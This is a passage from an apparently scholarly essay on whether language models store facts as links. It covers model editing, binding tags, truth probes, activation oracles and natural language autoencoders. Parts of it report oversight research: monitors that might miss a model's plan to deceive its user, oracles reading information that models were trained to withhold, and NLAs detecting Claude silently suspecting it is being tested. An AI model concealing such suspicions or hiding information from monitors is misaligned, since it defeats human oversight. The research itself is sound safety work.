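Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which are often interpretable but don't amount to knowledge. The toothache result supports this view. The high scores for Prince's other names in RippleEdits are evidence against it, since an edit that affected only certain words would not carry over to other names. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) takes an intermediate view, that fixed knowledge neurons are a simplification and the neurons that matter can depend on how someone asks for the fact.

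### Relations that a linear map can read

The best evidence for something like links comes from how models retrieve facts. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what GPT-J does between reading "Miles Davis plays the" and answering "trumpet". They proposed that, for a given relation, a single linear map can approximate this computation for any subject:

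o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the model's vector for the subject in a middle layer, and o is the vector from which the model produces its answer. Each relation has its own W, which is different from the MLP matrix that ROME edits. The researchers estimated W by measuring how small changes in s affect o for eight examples, such as Miles Davis, and averaging the results, rather than by training it on right answers. The constant β corrects for this estimate's tendency to understate how much o changes.

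They then tried the map on new subjects. For 48% of the 47 relations, it gave the model's own answer for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the right person for 69 companies. The map failed most often on relations whose answers were people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible names.

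The maps also passed a causal test. If the model uses something like W to get from Miles Davis to the trumpet, one can run the map backwards to find out how to change the musician's vector:

change in s = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

If o′ comes from a guitarist, this change should make the model answer "guitar". For almost every relation, such edits succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's ordinary answers.

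In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues put a false statement such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" in the prompt repeatedly, so that GPT-J would almost always repeat it. The capital map, applied to the model's vector for "England", still ranked the true answer first in 54% of these tests. In those cases, the false statement had not replaced what the model had retrieved about England.

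A map that takes any musician to an instrument comes close to a link label with a definite meaning. It separates the relation from its subject and object, and researchers can test it on people who weren't among the eight examples. But applying the map is more like reading one field of a record than following a link, because earlier layers have already added information about the trumpet to the vector for Miles Davis. The map also goes only from subject to object, and it doesn't show which weights supplied that information. A model could retrieve a fact this way and still store it in a form that nobody can rewrite by changing one place.

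### Editing in 2025 and 2026

ROME changes one fact, but keeping a model up to date requires changing thousands. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that many edits are harder than one because small unwanted changes add up and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. The LessWrong post says that ROME could handle about ten edits before the model got noticeably worse, whereas a successor, MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, could handle thousands.

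Newer methods hold up over more edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) made 500 edits in a row, each from a passage of ordinary text, and its method kept accuracy on three general language tests close to the original level while the older methods collapsed. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) tests methods over 4,000 edits. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that every method it compares eventually declines, though some last longer than others. On a benchmark of edits about events, even a single ROME edit to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reduced the score for preserving other knowledge from 56.7 to 23.4, while raising the score for using the new information elsewhere from 7.1 to 17.4.

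Researchers have also found that the usual way of scoring edits is too generous. Many tests use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the desired answer word by word and checks only whether it predicts each next word. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit meant to make a model identify a picture of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Under teacher forcing, the edit looked almost perfect. When the model generated its own answer, it produced reasoning that the building was at UNAM and that the new claim was wrong, then gave the old answer.

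Letting the model write its own answer is an improvement, but the scoring can still miss a reversal. *HoReN* (2026) compares such answers with the desired answer word piece by word piece and stops at the desired answer's length. If the desired answer were "Rome", a model that wrote "Rome" and then corrected itself to "Paris" would get full marks.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds questions to which the new answer is wrong. Many evaluations include no questions about where the Eiffel Tower is *not*, so a model that outputs "Rome" whenever the tower comes up can score very well. When the researchers tested models with negated questions and fact-checking tasks, they found that even the best methods often relied on such shortcuts. They compare current editing to adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for a small change that forces a particular output.

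As of late 2026, researchers can reliably make a model give a new answer to a particular question, and the better methods can do this hundreds of times without obvious damage. But researchers still can't count on the model to treat the new answer as a fact.

### What did the edit change?

Woods's distinction between links that assert and links that define helps to separate three things an edit might do.

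If the edit changes an *assertion*, the model still represents the same tower but now places it in Rome. Its height and designer should stay the same, and the model should give Rome as its location however the prompt refers to it. If the edit changes a *definition*, the name "Eiffel Tower" now refers to something else, so many of the tower's other properties could change too. If the edit changes an *association between words*, the result should depend on which words are in the prompt.

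The evidence contains some of each. The train to Rome is what we would expect from a changed assertion. The dentist who returns with "tooth pain" looks like a word association. Another of Meng and colleagues' examples could be a changed definition. They edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and it then described him as a physician who had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues counted the physician as a success because the edit carried over to new sentences. But Curie could have worked in medicine and still discovered radium, and the model seems to have replaced him with a more typical medical scientist.

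*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that using ROME or MEMIT to change one relation of a subject also disturbs its other relations. This is to be expected, because both methods replace a layer's whole contribution about the subject. The paper proposes a method that edits individual neurons and does less damage.

It isn't always clear what a correct edit would do, either. Hase and colleagues' later *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems, some of which would remain even with a perfect editing tool. One is that people want to be able to make any edit, but many edits have consequences that nobody knows. For example, changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome leaves open whether someone moved it or built it there, and whether the 1889 World's Fair, for which it was built, was also in Rome.

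A semantic network has the same difficulty. Redirecting one link gives a definite answer only because the program follows whatever links are there, including outdated ones. In Woods's example of the dog that bit the man, we had to know how someone had identified the dog before we could tell whether the rabies should move from Rex to Fido. A model shouldn't lose marks for failing to draw a conclusion that the edit leaves open. But some of the conclusions that models fail to draw do follow from the edit, such as that Prince's new brother has Prince as a sibling.

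*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* also questions the assumption that language models have beliefs to edit. The next section considers what would count as a belief.

### A poor tool, or no link?

Someone who believes in stored links can reply that the editing methods caused all these failures, so the failures don't show that the links are absent.

The reply has some support. Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average across RippleEdits, so the model could work out many of the consequences when the prompt contained the fact. Zhong and colleagues got much better results on chained questions by keeping the new facts in a separate list and having the model check each step of its reasoning against it. These results show that the models could reason from the new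 facts, but they don't show that the old facts were stored as links.

Changing activations has also worked better than one would expect from past attempts to change weights. For example, Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California in Claude's activations. But the swap changed only which state Claude looked up, not its stored facts about states, so it doesn't show that "Austin is the capital of Texas" is stored in its own place in the weights.

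The tools are also improving. A model might look up the second fact of a chain in a later layer than the first, where a single edit wouldn't reach it, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests making the same edit at several layers. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to work out what else should change, which might make editing more useful but moves the inference outside the model. In a semantic network, changing one link was enough because the consequences were never stored separately. If a model needs a new edit for each consequence, either it stores them separately or the tool didn't edit their common source.

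The reversal curse is harder to attribute to the editing tool, since it arises in ordinary training. A better editor could show that the other failures come from the tool. It would have to make a small change to the weights that moves the tower to Rome under every description, in both directions and through chains of questions, without changing anything else the model says about Paris and Rome. That would show that a model *can* hold a fact in a form that behaves like a link. Showing that the original fact was stored that way would take further evidence, because edits can override what other layers contribute.

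## Can features carry propositions, roles and belief?

A model can't store a fact that it has no way to represent, and a list of features may be too simple to represent one. We can see the problem by turning Woods's sentence about the dog round:

The dog that bit the man had rabies.

The man that bit the dog had rabies.

If a model has features for "dog", "man", "bite" and "rabies", all four would be active on both sentences, so a list of active features wouldn't show who bit whom or who had rabies. A feature for "not" would help only a little, because "The dog bit the man but didn't have rabies" and "The dog didn't bite the man but had rabies" would give the same list. Woods complained that a shared node for the dog hid how someone had identified it, but even that network recorded who bit whom.

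If every statement had its own feature, 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs would already require 100 million features for statements of the form "the dog bit the man", about three times as many as in Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary. People also constantly give models statements that nobody has written before. A model that can answer questions about them must have some way of combining their parts.

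### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a concept, while "the Golden Gate Bridge is large" is a proposition, which can be true or false. A system can have different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or one that represents "Don't kill humans". If a system represents that banks often refuse loans to some group of people, it matters whether the system believes this or has it as a goal.

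Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's most important attitudes as they change. Part of a log for a chess program might look like this:

goal: win the game

judgment, 80% sure: moving the queen to f8 wins

goal: move the queen to f8

A fuller log would also connect each attitude to the attitudes that led to it. That would make the log a semantic network whose nodes are propositions, and by Woods's standard it would need to specify exactly what a "led to" link means.

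Probes can already read some propositions. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes on a model given text about a small invented world, and the probes could detect whether, for example, the key was in the chest. But researchers have to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend the method from belief-like states to goals. SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for, but most of these are concepts at best, not propositions. Even a feature labelled "sycophancy" may not be a concept the model has, because the feature is active when the model flatters someone, and it is possible to flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

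Even a complete record of a system's behaviour may fit more than one log of its thoughts. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, raises this objection, which goes back to Quine and Donald Davidson. A program that moves its queen to f8 may want to win and judge that the move wins, or it may want to lose and judge that the move loses. The abstract concludes that a thought log might depend on the interpreter's choices as well as on the system.

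This objection is stronger against inferring attitudes from behaviour than against inferring them from a network's internal states. Like Harding, Chalmers looks at what a state carries information about and how the system uses it. In the chess case, a probe might find a state whose value is high in winning positions, and an intervention could show whether the program chooses moves that raise it. If it does, the two results together would rule out the interpretation that the program wants to lose. Some ambiguity would remain, as it did with the farmers who exchange fields by the rules of Othello.

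Propositions might also be the wrong units for describing a neural network. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude, and that the map in a mouse's brain isn't a set of sentences. He therefore allows "generalized" attitudes, so that even a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. This makes thought logging possible for systems with no sentences inside them, but it also makes a correct log weaker evidence about the system's format. In Smith's AlphaZero example, the reasons for a move existed only in the search as a whole. A log could include those reasons correctly without matching any particular part of the program, so its correctness wouldn't support the strong latent-network reading.

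### How models keep Alice and Bob apart

Language models can keep track of what goes with what, which researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where each person lives. To answer, a model must represent which person goes with which country, as well as the concepts "Alice", "Bob", "France" and "Thailand".

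Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives Alice and France a common tag, gives Bob and Thailand a different one, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. In their account, the tag is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the word:

activation for the k-th person = f(person) + b(k)

activation for the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

To find the tags, they took the average activation for the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first. The particular countries cancel out, leaving the difference between the two tags. They could then exchange the countries' tags while leaving the countries themselves alone, and do the same for people. These are the results for LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, scored by the answers that the original text supports:

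| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model put Alice in Bangkok. Swapping both restored the right answers, because Alice's tag matched France's again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

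The tags also carried over between tasks. On the countries task, with three people and three countries, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task with longer biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model seemed to use a different mechanism.

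A tag of this kind does part of what the node S13472 does in Woods's network for "John sold Mary a book". The tag has no content of its own and only marks which things belong together, so it loses nothing under McDermott's renaming test. Researchers can call the tags 0 and 1 without changing the result of the experiment.

Later work describes several binding mechanisms rather than a single tag. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes studies in which models keep track of order, so that they find what is in the second box by looking for the second fruit. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports tests of nine models on ten tasks, in which order worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. The models also used the paired word itself, finding "pie" through "Ann", for example, or a direct pointer to the answer.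 Drawing one "bound to" link for all these cases would hide the differences between the mechanisms.

In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt built on the tags to read out whole propositions. As Chalmers describes their method, one probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name and country belong together. The output is a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). They trained the probes on simple sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In some tests, the probes recovered the information in the text even when the model's answer contradicted it, for instance because of a malicious instruction in the prompt. This is much closer to a thought log than a list of features is, but the researchers supplied the predicate "LivesIn" and the range of possible answers.

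### Who bit whom

The model can pair Greg with Italy without representing which of them lives in the other, because only one of them is a person. But a dog and a man can each bite the other, so a tag that only marks them as belonging to the same bite would leave out which one bit the other. Woods's network recorded this by giving the agent and the patient differently labelled links.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a recent method for reading a model's concepts also captures such roles. Wes Gurnee and colleagues had identified a small part of the residual stream, which they called a workspace, that can be read as a list of words. They hoped it would let people monitor what a model was doing before it produced any output. But a model's plan to deceive its user could give the same list of words as a user's plan to deceive the model, and a safety monitor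 has to tell these cases apart.

Dawlah and colleagues wrote sentences that varied whether a person was the agent or the patient and whether that person came first or second, so that a probe couldn't use word order as a shortcut. Linear probes recovered the roles almost perfectly from the full activations of three open models. Probes limited to the workspace did worse than probes given a random part of the activations of equal size. Deleting the workspace's most active directions specifically damaged the handling of roles in one model but not in the other two.

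A successful probe shows only that the information is in the activations, as the experiments with control tasks and deleted properties showed. But reading off the concepts loses a distinction that is easy to find elsewhere in the same activations, so the "bag of concepts" seems to describe the researchers' tool better than it describes the model.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A system of structured symbols explains this easily, because it can put the same parts in different places. They argued that a neural network that merely activates a set of concepts doesn't explain this ability, and that a network that does explain it is just a way of building a symbol system.

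Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that vectors can have structure without being ordinary symbols. His method multiplies a vector for each thing by a vector for its role, then adds the products. Let dog be (1, 0) and man (0, 1), and let biter be (1, 0) and bitten (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other gives a small grid, with a row for each animal and a column for each role. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" then become

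1 0
0 1

and

0 1
1 0

If we added all four vectors, both sentences would give (2, 2). Feng and Steinhardt's tags work by addition, but they avoid this problem because the model keeps different words' activations separate.

The binding experiments partly support both sides. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a model needs more than a set of active concepts, and the tags behave a lot like variables in a program. But Feng and Steinhardt found that blends of two tags can serve as new tags, and that the model confuses tags that are too close together. Ordinary symbols don't work like that, since a pointer to node 12 is not partly a pointer to node 13. These findings seem to fit Smolensky's view better, at least for the models and simple texts studied.

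### From truth to belief

A model could represent all the roles in a proposition correctly without representing the proposition as true. "Greg doesn't live in Italy" and "Does Greg live in Italy?" both connect Greg with Italy, but neither asserts that he lives there. Woods wanted semantic networks to be able to store a proposition without asserting it, and the corresponding question for a neural network is whether anything inside it marks a proposition as true.

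In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers, or probes, on the activations that models produced while reading true and false statements. The probes were right 71 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. A probe that has learned something about truth should also be able to handle negated statements, but probes of this type generalized badly when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested them on such statements.

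Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found two directions that matter, one for truth in general and one whose sign flips when a statement is negated. In a simplified version, the activation is

h = tg + tpq

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and q are directions at right angles. Suppose that g has length 1 and q has length 2. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the direction g + q, and its score will be

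h · (g + q) = t(1 + 4p)

This is 5t for affirmative statements, which has the right sign, but −3t for negated ones, so the probe gets all of those wrong. If the training data include both kinds, the q part cancels out and the probe learns g. On this account the models did represent truth, but the researchers had trained their probes on too narrow a set of sentences.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found more support for truth directions in 2023, though with short, simple statements. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others, and moving activations along a truth direction could make a model treat a false statement as true. But when Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes in 2024 to detect errors in models' own answers, the probes generalized poorly from one dataset to another, which suggests that no single direction marks truth in every setting.

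Even a reliable direction might represent something other than what the model takes to be true. Collin Burns and colleagues searched for truth without labels, by finding a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that other properties could also pass this test. If most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation, so the method might instead find what people commonly believe.

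In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The state should usually match the facts in areas where the model has had a good chance to learn them.
- **Coherence.** The states for related statements should fit together, so that a model doesn't give high probability to both a claim and its negation.
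- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should do this job across different subjects.
- **Use.** The state should affect what the model does.

They treat these as matters of degree, which seems sensible, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. Truth directions do fairly well on accuracy and use for simple statements, but Orgad's results are evidence against uniformity. Models edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome do badly on coherence, because their other answers often don't reflect what follows from the edit.

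A model's output is also an uncertain guide to what it represents as true. GPT-J could repeat a false statement that England's capital is Oslo while Hernandez and colleagues' map still recovered London from its activations. A thought log would have to distinguish the claims in the text, what the model would output next and what the model treats as true. None of these experiments shows how to recognize a goal.

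### Describing activations in sentences

English sentences can express roles, negation and attitudes, so instead of listing features, one might have a language model describe the activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle is a copy of a model, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. Researchers add these activations to those of placeholder words in the oracle's prompt, then ask a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

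Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. They then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. In another test, the model followed an encoded instruction but did not reveal it. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind.

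But an oracle is a language model with knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether the answers from earlier methods of this kind reflected that knowledge or the knowledge of the model being read. On a common set of factual questions, a Llama model trained to read activations averaged 64% accuracy. The same model scored just as well when it read the original text instead of the activations.

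They next invented people and attributes for them, and taught these facts only to the target model. The describing models recovered none of them. Then they taught the facts only to the describing model, so a faithful description of the target should have contained none of them. The describing model trained to read activations still gave the invented answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but guessing does not easily explain the higher figures.

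Karvonen and colleagues' broader training seems to help. They taught models made-up combinations of ordinary attributes, and their oracles for open models named the right one about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. So the oracles can read something that isn't in the prompt, though they are wrong more often than right. They also give an answer even when the evidence is poor. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that measuring how often twenty answers agree gives a usable estimate of confidence.

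This matters for roles as well as facts. When an oracle describes a bite in English, the grammar forces it to specify who bit whom, even if the activation it receives doesn't contain that information. If it receives only "dog", "man" and "bite", it will probably write that the dog bit the man, because dogs usually do the biting. The sentence would look like a recovered proposition, and it would usually be true. Testing the oracle on cases where a man bites a dog would show whether it reads the roles from the activation or fills in the usual ones.

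### Sentences that rebuild the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, have a check that oracles lack. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation h into a short text z, and a second copy to turn the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

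‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. An NLA is thus like an SAE with English text in place of the list of features. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The text could have become a private code between the two copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they depended mostly on the ordinary meanings of the words. This is a kind of renaming test that replaces words while keeping their meanings, and it could not have been run on the old HAPPINESS node.

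Explanations that allow reconstruction can still be false. They contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. The mistakes were often close to the truth, such as naming a historical source that fitted the subject but wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the explanations for general themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the explanations for neighbouring words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes extensions that reduce the number of false claims, but also reports that longer training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

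Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test itself, because a sentence can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without correctly describing what the activation does. They compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. If both led to the same reconstruction, the test would not favor the better explanation. This is Frege's distinction between sense and reference, which Woods applied to the morning star and the evening star.

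Roles raise a similar difficulty. Suppose that who bit whom accounts for 1% of the variation in an activation, and that a description with the right roles recovers 70% of the total. Leaving the roles out would lower this to 69%. Reversing them would flip the sign of that part of the reconstruction, which doubles the error compared with leaving them out and quadruples the squared error, lowering the total to 66%. Training therefore rewards the right roles only slightly, and a real NLA misses 20 to 40% of the variation anyway. A good overall score is weak evidence that any particular sentence has its subject and object the right way round.

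An intervention would be a better test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done something like it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. One could do the same with "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", and then ask the model who needs a bandage. If the answer changes, the sentences carry roles that the model can use.

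Another edit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to changing an attitude such as belief. They asked Claude for an odd number while the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of Claude's activations and adjusted the activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the edit could have the same effect on either.

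The same dispute affects the most important use of NLAs so far, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. On 10 of 16 safety and capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model's answers never mentioned it. The explanations mentioned it in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed level when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

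These results show that the explanations track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. It could be a belief that this is a test or a representation of how artificial the prompt looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the model's true belief "unobservable", and Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, gives the same reason for using reconstruction as a substitute for checking accuracy directly. The word "believes" may also come partly from the describing model's initial training. Before the reconstruction training, it learned from summaries by another Claude model, which had been told to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about".

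Sentences restore the form of a proposition, and readers don't have to guess what "the dog bit the man" means, as they would with a feature label. But the describing model chose the sentence, and researchers still have to show that its subject, its object and its verb of belief each correspond to something in the activations. For "believes", Herrmann and Levinstein's standards suggest that a state meaning "this is a test" should lower the model's confidence that real people will be affected, in coding tests as well as in stories about blackmail. Turning that state up or down should also change how the model behaves.
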